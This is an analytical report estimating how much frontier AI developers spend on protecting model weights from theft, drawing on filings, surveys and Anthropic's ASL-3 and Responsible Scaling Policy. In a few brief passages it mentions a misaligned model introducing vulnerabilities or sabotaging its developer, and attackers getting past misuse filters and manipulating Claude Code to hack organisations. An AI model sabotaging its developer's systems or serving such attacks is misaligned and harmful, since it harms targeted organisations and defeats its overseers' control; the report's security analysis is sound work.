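The value of a defence depends on the loss it prevents. Suppose a theft would do $20 billion of harm, and a set of measures would cut its probability over five years from 50 to 20 per cent. The expected saving is 0.3 × $20 billion = $6 billion, whatever the attacker spends. If the company bears only $5 billion of the harm and others bear the rest, the measures are worth $1.5 billion to the company. Nevo gives this difference as one reason market incentives alone won't produce enough security.

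### A worked range for one developer

This rough cost estimate is for a hypothetical Company C, which has reached SL3 and wants SL5 for its most sensitive models. It will use those models only for its own research. It needs one 100-megawatt site and sells older models from elsewhere. It spends $5 billion a year on the research that would move onto the isolated network. The estimate spreads one-off costs evenly over five years without interest and assumes that every additional employee costs $500,000 a year, including overheads. The cost of a one-year delay comes from the Carnegie Endowment. All the other numbers are assumptions, chosen to be round and easy to replace.

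| Extra cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Site (the building without chips costs $1 billion) | Security adds 20%: $200 million | Security adds 100%: $1 billion |
| Secure offices for researchers | $50 million | $200 million |
| Chip development and shielded racks | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Auditing or rewriting 10 million lines of code | 20,000 lines per engineer per year: $250 million | 5,000 lines per engineer per year: $1 billion |
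| Delay in opening the site | None | One year: $500 million |
| **One-off total** | **$700 million** | **$3.7 billion** |
| One-off total, per year | $140 million | $740 million |
| Staff, per year | 20 round-the-clock posts and 100 specialists: $100 million | 60 round-the-clock posts and 700 specialists: $500 million |
| Slower research, per year | 5% loss of speed: $263 million | 30% loss of speed: $2.14 billion |
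| **Yearly total** | **about $0.5 billion** | **about $3.4 billion** |

The price of slower research is the extra money Company C would need to get back to its old output. If R is its yearly research spending and p is the share of speed it loses, each dollar now buys only (1 − p) as much research as before. Matching the old output takes R ÷ (1 − p), so:

**cost of slower research = R × p ÷ (1 − p)**

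If R is $5 billion, a 10 per cent loss costs about $560 million a year, a 20 per cent loss $1.25 billion and a 50 per cent loss $5 billion. The cost rises faster than the percentage because the loss also slows the extra research.

Lost research speed makes up more than half of the yearly total in both cases, and it can make the low case more expensive than the high one. If Company C pays the high price for everything else but loses only 5 per cent of its research speed, it pays about $1.5 billion a year. If it pays the low price for everything else but loses 30 per cent, the total is about $2.4 billion. One credible measurement of the slowdown from a test like Anthropic's would therefore narrow the range more than detailed quotes from builders. The research cost would probably be lower for SL4, since RAND doesn't require a completely isolated network at that level, but there is no published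 basis for estimating how much lower.

The result is compatible with Nevo's "tens of billions". If Company C needed a 1,000-megawatt site, and the high-case cost of securing it rose in proportion, the one-off total would be about $12 billion even with no delay. The building would add $10 billion, excluding chips.

The formula's weakest point is its assumption that money can replace lost speed. Company C may not be able to hire more good researchers or buy more chips, and some work has to happen in sequence. At a 30 per cent loss, a project that used to take 12 months takes about 17. How much that delay harms the company depends mostly on its rivals. AI Lab Watch and Nevo both argue that a company that adopts strong security alone falls behind competitors that don't. If all the companies accepted the same restrictions, each would still pay for its buildings and guards but would lose much less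 ground to the others.

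## What filings and statements reveal about security budgets and staff

The spending gap depends on S, the amount a developer spends on security in a year. No frontier developer is known to have published that figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from stock-market filings, one set of leaked accounts, press reports and the recollections of a former employee.

### Anthropic's accounts

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, discloses the finances of a company that does little besides frontier AI, so it is more useful here than the accounts of a large group like Alphabet, where AI is one business among many.

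Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives its operating loss as $693 million. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.0 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up $8.945 billion of this. Personnel cost another $3.152 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If those two lines don't overlap, about $4.9 billion is left for everything else. (Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but most of it came from revaluing financial instruments and has nothing to do with running the company.)

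Neither article mentions a separate line for security. Nor does *Anthropic*, a longer analysis by the research firm Sacra that draws on the filing's first amendment. US accounting rules don't require such a line. Security costs are probably spread across all three amounts. The salaries of security engineers belong under personnel, and the servers that store access logs belong under compute and infrastructure. Guards, outside testers, software licences and alterations to buildings probably fall into the remaining $4.9 billion. An investor could not tell from these totals whether Anthropic spends $100 million or $2 billion a year on security.

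Analysts who specialise in AI companies' spending also lack separate figures for security. The research group Epoch AI has broken down the costs of three developers, Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research, other computing, staff, and everything else. For Anthropic, it could not separate out even staff costs, because it was working from press reports about the company's projections.

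The accounts do show that Anthropic could afford to spend much more on security than it could a few years ago. Sacra reports that on 30 September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, against $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due within 12 months. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. The high case for the hypothetical Company C came to about $3.4 billion a year, or a tenth of Anthropic's operating costs at the rate of early 2026. EconoTimes lists infrastructure, operating costs, and hiring and keeping staff as possible uses of the proceeds, and any of these could include security.

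One published guess puts the cost of SL5 much higher. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said he had no well-calibrated estimate. A third of Anthropic's operating costs in early 2026 would be about $11 billion a year. But the share needed for SL5 has probably fallen since his talk, because the company has grown enormously and much of its spending goes on computing. Renting more chips elsewhere to serve customers doesn't raise the cost of a shielded building.

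### What Anthropic tells investors about the threat

An S-1 must also list the main risks to the business. This section takes up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). According to Zhou's (2026) paraphrase in *The China Clause*, the section describes model weights as high-value targets for espionage and theft by states.

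This disclosure is better evidence about the threat than about the defence. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company leaves out of a registration statement, so Anthropic has good reason to include the theft of its weights if it considers the danger real. But for the same reason, companies tend to list every risk they can think of, including unlikely ones. The disclosure that states want the weights also doesn't show how likely they are to get them or how much Anthropic spends to stop them.

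Constantin quotes Anthropic as warning investors that people seeking jobs under false identities have already targeted it and that it expects this to continue. The company adds that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

The filing also shows how much screening it takes to guard against this. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, a net gain of more than 200 people a month for 21 months. Someone has to check each new hire's identity and background. Rapid hiring also gives states more openings to plant an agent, a tactic RAND's experts already thought likely to work for the strongest attackers.

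Several other passages in the filing seem to be about protecting the weights but concern different problems. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports. These safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with malware, are meant to prevent misuse and misbehaviour of the models. The article also relays Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-supported group that manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into about 30 organisations in 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's product against others and did not steal the model.

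Distillation is closer to theft. Rivals query a model many times and train their own model on the answers, which gives them some of its abilities without a copy of the weights. Anthropic tells investors that third parties have tried this. Its spending on detecting these attempts protects valuable know-how but does not keep intruders out of its servers. Anthropic would have to decide whether to count that spending before it could publish a figure for S.

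Legal compliance similarly makes total security spending harder to measure. Zhou notes that under US export controls, employees of certain nationalities may need government authorisation to see particular technology or source code, even inside the United States. A system that enforces this rule also limits what a spy could reach. If one company charged the system to security and another to its legal department, their published security budgets would differ even if their defences were identical.

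### SpaceX, OpenAI and the large groups

SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, made its prospectus public in May 2026. The figure in it most relevant to AI security spending is what Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing capacity, which is $15 billion a year at the full rate. According to The Star's *Anthropic nears first quarterly profit, agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion monthly* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at both of SpaceX's AI data-centre clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, until May 2029.

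Part of the rent presumably pays for protecting the sites, as with any rented data centre, and Anthropic would record that part as a computing cost. A competitor also controls the buildings where Anthropic's models may run. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic has little reason to pay for shielded rooms or other alterations that take years to build.

SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to protect, so if it published a single security budget for the whole company, an outsider would still have to work out how much went towards protecting xAI's models.

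OpenAI has not yet published a registration statement. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post from late October, that the company had filed a draft by June and that observers now expect it to list its shares in 2027. The draft will become public shortly before OpenAI starts marketing the shares.

The writer Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises the accounts. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. The published summary does not separate the cost of protecting Microsoft's data centres from the price of the chips and electricity, so these payments present the same difficulty as Anthropic's rent, on a similar scale.

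Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft file annual reports with the SEC. The cybersecurity section of each report describes how the company manages the risk of attacks and who is responsible for it, including the board's role and which committee hears about security problems. SEC rules don't require this section to include a security budget or the number of security staff, and readers can't learn the size of the security team from it.

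A total for any of these groups would also be hard to use. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, but it also protects a search engine, an email service and a cloud business. Its security budget would far overestimate S for DeepMind, and the amount in DeepMind's own accounts would probably be too low, as with the fictional Company B. Meta's total would similarly include protecting its social networks. Microsoft's would cover its own AI work and the data centres it runs for OpenAI, but also Windows and its other software.

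### The size of the security teams

The only public figures for the size of a frontier developer's security team come from Ladish, and both are for Anthropic. He said that in 2022 the team was just him and Ben Mann, both working on it part-time. By February 2024 it had grown to "a few dozen people" under Jason Clinton, who had come from Google, and was due to double soon.

The 2022 figure is more reliable than the 2024 one, because Ladish was on the team in 2022 and knew its size at first hand. He had left well before 2024, and he later added a note to the talk saying that his remarks about Anthropic reflected his understanding as an outsider. "A few dozen" could mean 25 people or 60. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the team doubled.

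His second figure can be compared with Anthropic's total headcount. Pasricha's undated newsletter *Pro Weekly*, apparently from late 2023, reported that Anthropic had 300 employees and OpenAI had 770. If both numbers for Anthropic are roughly right, about one in ten of its employees worked on security in early 2024. That is a high share for a software company, though less surprising for a small one already worried about spies.

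Security staff may not make up the same share of Anthropic's 5,300 employees in 2026. The company has since grown to more than 11,900 customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year, and many of its new staff probably sell to or support them. Its security team could have grown tenfold and still be a smaller share of the company than before.

AI also makes headcount a poorer measure of security work than it was in 2022. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research. If the models also review code for flaws or search logs for intruders, 10 engineers may do work that once took 30, and some of the cost moves from personnel to computing. The models could also add to security work, since Anthropic warns that a misaligned model might introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems.

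### Recruits from intelligence agencies

The Financial Times report of 24 November 2026 on OpenAI's recruits from the CIA also covered Anthropic's recruits from the US intelligence community. In her summary of the report, Constantin describes the Anthropic recruits as working in "internal risk", which means watching the company's own staff. She also names Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency and sits on OpenAI's board. At Anthropic, she names David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt, both members of the national security advisory council the company set up in 2025.

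Counting all these people as security staff would exaggerate how much capacity the companies have gained, because their jobs are very different. A corporate security chief runs a department, and an internal-risk investigator looks for disloyal or compromised employees. A board member or outside adviser can press for a larger security budget but does not do routine security work such as checking access logs.

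Constantin gives no number for the recruits from the CIA or the wider intelligence community. The number matters because two former officers could advise on how foreign services recruit sources, but a company would need a much larger team to investigate suspicious behaviour among thousands of employees. The Financial Times relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, and the companies' statements to the newspaper, as Constantin relays them, include no figure either. OpenAI called protecting its technology, data and people a matter of national importance, and Anthropic said it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk.

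The hires suggest that the companies have begun preparing for attacks by states, since a company worried only about criminal hackers would have little use for people who have spent their careers dealing with foreign intelligence services. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team that includes people with experience of intelligence agencies, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have started on at least that item. It is one of the quicker items to act on, because a former officer can start work within months, while a new generation of secure chips takes years.

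A staff count would not include some of the other changes in the same report. OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and it separates private meeting rooms from public ones. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need advance approval. Much of the cost of such measures is construction and rent, which a finance department might well record under property.

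### Counting security staff from outside

The companies don't publish the size of their security teams, but outsiders can try to count the staff. They usually use professional networking sites, where employees list their employer and job title, and the companies' job advertisements.

To use profiles, an analyst searches for people who name the company as their current employer and have a title containing a word such as "security". The analyst then reads the profiles, removes people who do something else, and adjusts for employees who have no visible profile:

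**estimated staff = profiles found × share who really work on security ÷ share of security staff with a visible profile**

Suppose a search for a fictional Company D finds 200 people, and a closer reading suggests that 120 of them (60 per cent) protect the company's own systems. The team has 150 members if 80 per cent of them have visible profiles, and 300 if only 40 per cent do.

The last share is the hardest to estimate. If a company has published its total headcount, the analyst can start by checking what share of its employees appear on the site. For instance, 4,240 profiles naming Anthropic as the employer would be 80 per cent of a headcount of 5,300. But security staff have more reason than most to stay hidden, because a foreign intelligence service can use a public profile to learn whom to approach and what that person works on. Former intelligence officers may be especially careful.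 The company-wide share is therefore likely to be too high for the security team, which would make an estimate of the team's size too low.

Relying on job titles can make a count of security staff too high or too low. At an AI company, a "safety" researcher may study whether models behave as intended, and a "safeguards" or "trust and safety" team usually deals with customers who abuse the product. Someone with "cybersecurity" in their title may be testing how well a model can hack. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which looks for vulnerabilities in customers' code, and an engineer who builds it could easily have "security" in their title without protecting Anthropic itself. A search for "security" would include many people who don't protect the company, and it would probably miss the "internal risk" staff, whose work is directly about stopping spies.

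Headcounts based on people's stated employers also leave out contractors. Guards often work for a security firm and name that firm as their employer. The specialists who carry out test attacks may come from a consultancy and spend three weeks a year at the company. At a rented data centre, the people who control entry may work for Google, Microsoft or SpaceX. A developer that buys most of its protection from outside will therefore look weaker than one that employs everybody directly, even if both have the same number of people on duty.

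Profiles also go out of date. Some people leave a company and forget to update theirs, while new employees may wait months to announce the move. At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, late announcements probably cause the larger error.

Job advertisements avoid some of these problems because they describe the work in detail. An advertisement for someone to investigate insider threats or build isolated networks shows which capabilities the company wants, and sometimes which ones it lacks. California also requires advertisements to state a pay range, which helps in estimating costs.

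Job advertisements are much less useful for measuring the size of a security team than for showing what kinds of work it is recruiting for, because they list vacancies rather than employees. Ten vacancies could mean that a team of 20 is growing by half or that a team of 200 is replacing people who left. A company may hire five engineers through one advertisement, or post the same job in three cities and hire one person. It may also fill its most sensitive posts without advertising them. An analyst who records the advertisements every month can see when a company starts recruiting for a new kind of security work, but needs another source for the number of people it already employs.

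Even an exact headcount would leave a wide range for the cost. Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 ran at $6.3 billion a year, or about $1.2 million for each of the 5,300 employees it had in September. The average for the first half was probably higher, because the company had fewer people then. Much of this is pay in shares, and security staff may receive more or less than the average. The estimate for Company C assumed $500,000 per employee. At that rate, the lower count of 150 people at Company D would cost $75 million a year. The higher count of 300 people at $1.2 million each would cost $360 million, nearly five times as much, before adding contractors, equipment or buildings.

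### The public record by company

The table lists the public figures on security spending and staff. An empty cell in either security column means that no figure is known, not that the figure is zero. The table includes total staff numbers only to give a sense of scale, and omits them for the last four companies because a total for the whole group would mostly count people who work on other things.

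| Company | Security budget | Security staff | All staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | | 2, both part-time | | 2022 | *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* |
| Anthropic | | | 300 | Apparently late 2023 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | | "A few dozen", seen from outside | | February 2024 | *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* |
| Anthropic | | | About 940 | End of 2024 | EconoTimes |
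| Anthropic | | | About 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | | | 770 | Apparently late 2023 | Pasricha |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | | | | | |
| Meta | | | | | |
| Microsoft | | | | | |
| xAI (SpaceX) | | | | | |

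## Estimating undisclosed spending from other organisations' budgets

Hundreds of companies tell surveys what share of their revenue goes on security. An analyst can apply that share to a developer's revenue. The result is imputed spending, an estimate of an undisclosed budget made by applying other organisations' ratios to a known figure:

**imputed spending = developer's size × (comparison group's security spending ÷ comparison group's size)**

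Size can be measured by revenue, IT budget or number of employees, as long as the same measure is used for the developer and the comparison group. If a group of software companies spends 1 per cent of revenue on security, a developer with revenue of $10 billion is estimated to spend $100 million. Repeating the calculation with other groups and other measures of size gives a range.

### Survey ratios

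IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* draws on answers collected from 587 security chiefs between April and August 2025. On average, their companies spent 0.69 per cent of revenue on security, or 10.9 per cent of the IT budget. Pay made up 39 per cent of the security budget, software 29 per cent and outsourcing 12 per cent.

IANS sells research, advice and consulting to security chiefs, and its partner in the survey, Artico Search, recruits them. Both firms do better when security budgets grow, and they suggest that readers use the figures to argue for more money. This commercial interest probably has little effect on the spending ratios, since no single respondent can move an average of several hundred answers much. It is a stronger reason for caution about their finding that only 11 per cent of security chiefs think they have enough staff.

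The Retail & Hospitality Information Sharing and Analysis Center (RH-ISAC), whose member companies share information about attacks, runs a separate survey of large organisations. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*, the 2026 edition put security spending at 0.75 per cent of revenue in 2025, up from 0.57 per cent a year earlier, and at 5.8 per cent of the IT budget.

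The two surveys roughly agree on security spending as a share of revenue, but RH-ISAC's figures are inconsistent. Security averaged 5.8 per cent of IT spending, and IT spending averaged 3.9 per cent of revenue. Together these imply security spending of only 0.23 per cent of revenue, less than a third of the reported 0.75 per cent. This can happen when different companies answer different questions, or when a few companies with unusual ratios pull up an average. An analyst using the same survey could therefore get very different estimates by starting from IT budgets or from revenue.

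Definitions of security spending also vary. Avasant, which sells benchmarks too, describes a measure in *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* that excludes the current year's capital spending. This may not matter much for most companies, but if a developer built a shielded building, that year's figure would include little or none of the construction cost.

### JPMorgan Chase as a comparison

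A large bank is a closer match for a frontier developer than a hotel chain, because both states and organised criminals attack banks. JPMorgan Chase has also disclosed more than most. In his letter to shareholders about 2018, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank spent about $600 million a year on security, with about 3,000 people involved. SecurityWeek's *With $600 Million Cybersecurity Budget, JPMorgan Chief Endorses AI and Cloud* gives the bank's revenue for the year as $111.5 billion, so security took about 0.54 per cent of it.

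This allows a small test of the method. The earliest ratio IANS gives is 0.50 per cent of revenue, for 2020. Applying it to JPMorgan's 2018 revenue gives $558 million, 7 per cent below Dimon's figure. Estimating spending from revenue can therefore work well for companies of the kind common in these surveys, such as financial firms, which made up about a fifth of the 2025 sample.

The IT ratio is harder to reconcile with what the bank has disclosed. Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears* reports a technology budget of $20 billion for 2026. Security would cost $1.2 billion at RH-ISAC's ratio and $2.2 billion at IANS's, or two to four times what Dimon reported for 2018. Security spending may have grown that much in eight years, but the published staff numbers show no similar growth. Built In NYC (2023), a recruitment site, describes a cybersecurity and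 technology controls team of nearly 2,500 people. That is fewer than the 3,000 Dimon counted, though he may have included people outside that team.

It is also unclear what the $600 million includes. Divided among 3,000 people, it comes to $200,000 each for everything, including software and outside services. If pay took the usual 39 per cent, the bank would spend only $78,000 per person on it, which seems low for security specialists at a New York bank. Perhaps JPMorgan spent an unusually large share on pay, or other departments paid some of the 3,000.

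### Three estimates for Anthropic

**From revenue.** Anthropic told investors in October that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, relays. The amended prospectus of 2 November gives $16.956 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The correction changes the estimate by only about $4 million a year. Four such quarters would bring in $67.8 billion, and the survey ratios turn that into:

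- $67.8 billion × 0.69% = $468 million a year
- $67.8 billion × 0.75% = $509 million a year

Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months was much lower. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts it at $6.6 million per employee, or about $35 billion in total. At 0.69 per cent of that revenue, the estimate falls to $241 million. The estimate therefore depends far more on which revenue period is used than on which survey.

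**From headcount.** JPMorgan has 289,097 employees, according to Built In Charlotte's *JPMorganChase Innovation & Technology Culture* (2025). Dimon's $600 million works out at about $2,075 for each of them, though the budget is several years older than the headcount. Applied to Anthropic's 5,300 employees, that gives:

- 5,300 × $2,075 = $11 million a year

This figure is almost certainly far too low. It would pay for only 22 people at $500,000 each, with nothing left for software or guards, and Anthropic reportedly already had a few dozen security staff in February 2024.

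The headcount estimate is so low because Anthropic earns about 17 times as much revenue per employee as JPMorgan. JPMorgan spends 0.54 per cent of its revenue on security, and the same share of Anthropic's $35 billion would be $188 million, or 17 times the headcount estimate. Which estimate is more appropriate depends on whether security needs grow with revenue or with staff.

**From security staff.** In its safety framework, which links its models' capabilities to safeguards and security, Anthropic once said it expected one of its security standards to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to do security or "security-adjacent" work. That would be 265 to 530 people today.

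The cost per employee depends mainly on whether the analyst counts share-based pay. Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $2.463 billion in the third quarter but an ordinary operating loss of $567 million, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Donation charges explain $1.96 billion of the roughly $3.03 billion difference, which leaves about $1.07 billion of share-based pay. At that rate, share-based pay is about $0.8 million per employee a year. The $500,000 assumed for Company C is therefore close to the cash cost of an average Anthropic employee, while the $1.2 million average from the first half of 2026 includes shares.

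Dividing the cost of staff by their usual 39 per cent share of a security budget adds software, outside services and the rest:

- 265 × $500,000 ÷ 0.39 = $340 million a year
- 530 × $1.2 million ÷ 0.39 = $1.63 billion a year

The upper figure is probably too high, because non-staff costs such as software licences don't rise when engineers receive valuable shares. If those costs stay at the level estimated for $500,000 salaries, the total is about $1.05 billion. "Security-adjacent" is also a loose term and could include people whose main job is something else.

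| Starting point | Assumptions | Imputed spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | JPMorgan's spending per employee | $11 million |
| Revenue, last 12 months | 0.69% | $241 million |
| Revenue, third quarter × 4 | 0.69% to 0.75% | $468 million to $509 million |
| Security staff, low | 5% of employees at $500,000 | $340 million |
| Security staff, high | 10% of employees at $1.2 million | $1.63 billion |

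The highest estimate is about 150 times the lowest. Without the headcount estimate, which conflicts with what is known about the team, the estimates range from $241 million to $1.63 billion, still a nearly sevenfold difference.

### How well the ratios fit an AI developer

The table omits the IT ratio because Anthropic has no obvious equivalent of an ordinary company's IT budget. At most companies, IT means the laptops, software and servers that staff use to run the business. Anthropic uses most of its computing to train models and serve customers, and the cost of that computing can rise much faster than the cost of protecting it. Caijing puts Anthropic's third-quarter compute and infrastructure costs at about $9.9 billion, or 58 per cent of revenue. If all of that counted as IT, the survey ratios would imply security spending of $2.3 billion to $4.3 billion a year.

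An estimate based on computing costs would also change with the price of chips. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term contracts (quoted in Rijo). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects to replace this capacity with cheaper supply. The estimate of its security budget would then fall even if it kept all its security staff.

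Revenue is a better starting point, but it has been growing too fast for a fixed ratio to be reliable. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.382 billion. At 0.69 per cent, its imputed spending went from $38 million a year then to $468 million a year later. The company may have raised its security budget a great deal, but it is unlikely to have raised it twelvefold too. Recruiting and construction take time, so the ratio could easily overstate current spending. But a company with plenty of investors' money can spend ahead of its revenue, and the 2025 estimate may have been too low.

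The organisations IANS surveyed are in a very different position. Their security budgets grew by an average of 4 per cent in 2025. About 46 per cent of them had revenue of $1 billion or less, and only 8 per cent had more than $20 billion. The sample includes schools, hospitals, law firms and shops, few of which have to plan for an OC5 operation.

JPMorgan faces more capable attackers than most of the sample, but much of its security work is meant to keep payments running and account records correct for tens of millions of customers. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment or compensate the customer, whereas a developer cannot recall stolen weights. Spending the same share of revenue as JPMorgan would not give a developer the same protection against its main threat.

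A developer that took the threat from states seriously would probably spend a larger share of revenue than the surveys suggest, while a careless one might spend less. Imputation cannot distinguish between them, because it assumes that the developer spends like the comparison group. An imputed budget is therefore not evidence that a developer spends more or less than is normal for its size.

For the same reason, imputed budgets are useless for comparing developers. At 0.69 per cent of its 2025 revenue, OpenAI would have spent $90 million on security that year. Applying the same ratio to every developer would rank them by revenue, regardless of what each actually spent on security.

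### Whether a rough estimate is worth having

A critic could reasonably say that an estimate this weak is worse than none, because people tend to repeat a number without its range. If a newspaper reported that Anthropic spends $468 million a year on security, a legislator might take the figure as fact, even though it is only a survey average multiplied by one quarter's annualised revenue. A developer has a reason to dispute an estimate that is too low, but outsiders cannot rely on it to correct one that is too high, because a high estimate makes the developer look careful.

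These are good reasons not to publish a single figure, but without any estimate, people will still guess and may not explain how. A worked range lets readers replace an assumption they disagree with, and it can expose some bad guesses. For example, anyone who thinks Anthropic spends $10 million a year has to explain how that would cover even the small team it reportedly had in early 2024. A guess of $5 billion is also hard to explain, since even 530 security staff at $1.2 million each would account for only $636 million.

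The range is too wide to support finer claims, such as whether Anthropic spends $300 million or $900 million, or whether its budget rose last year. An analyst who uses it should give the date, the ratio and the period the revenue covers, because changing the period alone nearly doubles the estimate.

Disclosing the number of security staff and their average cost would help most to narrow the estimate. If Anthropic announced that it had 400 full-time security staff, the staff-based estimate would narrow from $340 million–$1.63 billion to about $510 million–$1.23 billion. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be about pay, and the company could reduce it by publishing the average cost per person without revealing anything about how its defences work.

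## What developers say about their own protection

A developer's safety framework is a better guide than an estimate of its security budget to how seriously the developer takes the threat from states. In a useful framework, the developer names the attackers it expects to stop, the attackers it leaves out, and the capabilities that would make it raise its security. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now require them to publish one.

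Anthropic publishes far more about its security than the other developers do, so the gaps in its security are easier to see but not necessarily larger.

### What Anthropic's ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 adds stronger filters against misuse and stronger protection for model weights than the baseline, ASL-2. *Activating ASL3 protections* announced the first use of ASL-3 in May 2025. Until then, all of Anthropic's models had run under ASL-2.

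Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series of periodic accounts of the dangers its models pose, came out in February and describes ASL-3 in some detail. The aim is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most attackers" means criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and companies that spy on their rivals. Anthropic excludes the following:

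- state programmes that target it specifically, for example with new chains of attack or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders

Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their permissions rather than their skill, which makes the word misleading. The term covers anyone, however unskilled, who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. It doesn't cover a skilled hacker on staff who has neither kind of access.

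Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address did not require protection against the larger group. One danger was that many people with little training would get help with biological weapons. Anthropic argued that they were more likely to get it by tricking the public model than by stealing the weights, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. Another danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not depend on theft.

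AI Lab Watch calls the exception dubious. Its author presumes that Anthropic added it at the last minute because it had to meet the standard and could not meet the old version. The timing fits that explanation, but Anthropic may instead have reread its rules closely before they took effect. The blog's technical objection is stronger. Many outside attackers can hack an employee's account or laptop, so a company vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those attackers. Anthropic's stated reason also doesn't cover theft by a state, because a government that steals one copy can do serious harm without giving it to thousands of amateurs.

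The February report lists ten security controls, several of which address stolen accounts. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. Users of privileged accounts must log in again every hour, and Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks even if the credentials are valid. Employees' devices run only approved software.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. It says only that this makes the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It does not publish the limit, which, as RAND's examples showed, determines whether a theft would take months or centuries.

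Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which it called non-binding, included decoys, such as fake model weights, that would reveal an intruder who touched them. They also included regular sweeps of offices for listening devices. Neither measure is on the February list, but that list covers only "notable" controls, so the company may well use both.

The scope of ASL-3 is also unclear for people who work at cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run machines that hold Anthropic's weights, and some of their employees can physically reach those machines. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exclusion for state-backed attackers doesn't apply to these employees, since they don't work for states. If so, ASL-3 has to protect the weights from them. The opposing view is that these employees are in scope, but existing controls are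 enough to stop anyone without authorised access to the weights. The published controls are too general to show which view is right.

### From a promise to a recommendation

Until February 2026, Anthropic also promised in its policy that its next level, ASL-4, "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", and that it would specify the details later. AI Lab Watch thought this sounded great but was no better than "trust us" without more of a plan.

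Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. In the version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It refers to RAND's scale only in the recommendations for the industry, where it calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds:

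- **Novel weapons.** A model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons.
- **Automated research.** Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress in AI has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

Anthropic promises much less for its own models than it recommends for the industry. At the first threshold, it will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. At the second, it will complete research projects on unusually strong security, and record and analyse all its critical development work. The projects are meant to explore protection against the best-resourced attackers in the world, but Anthropic doesn't promise to achieve it. It writes that it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally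 commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations.

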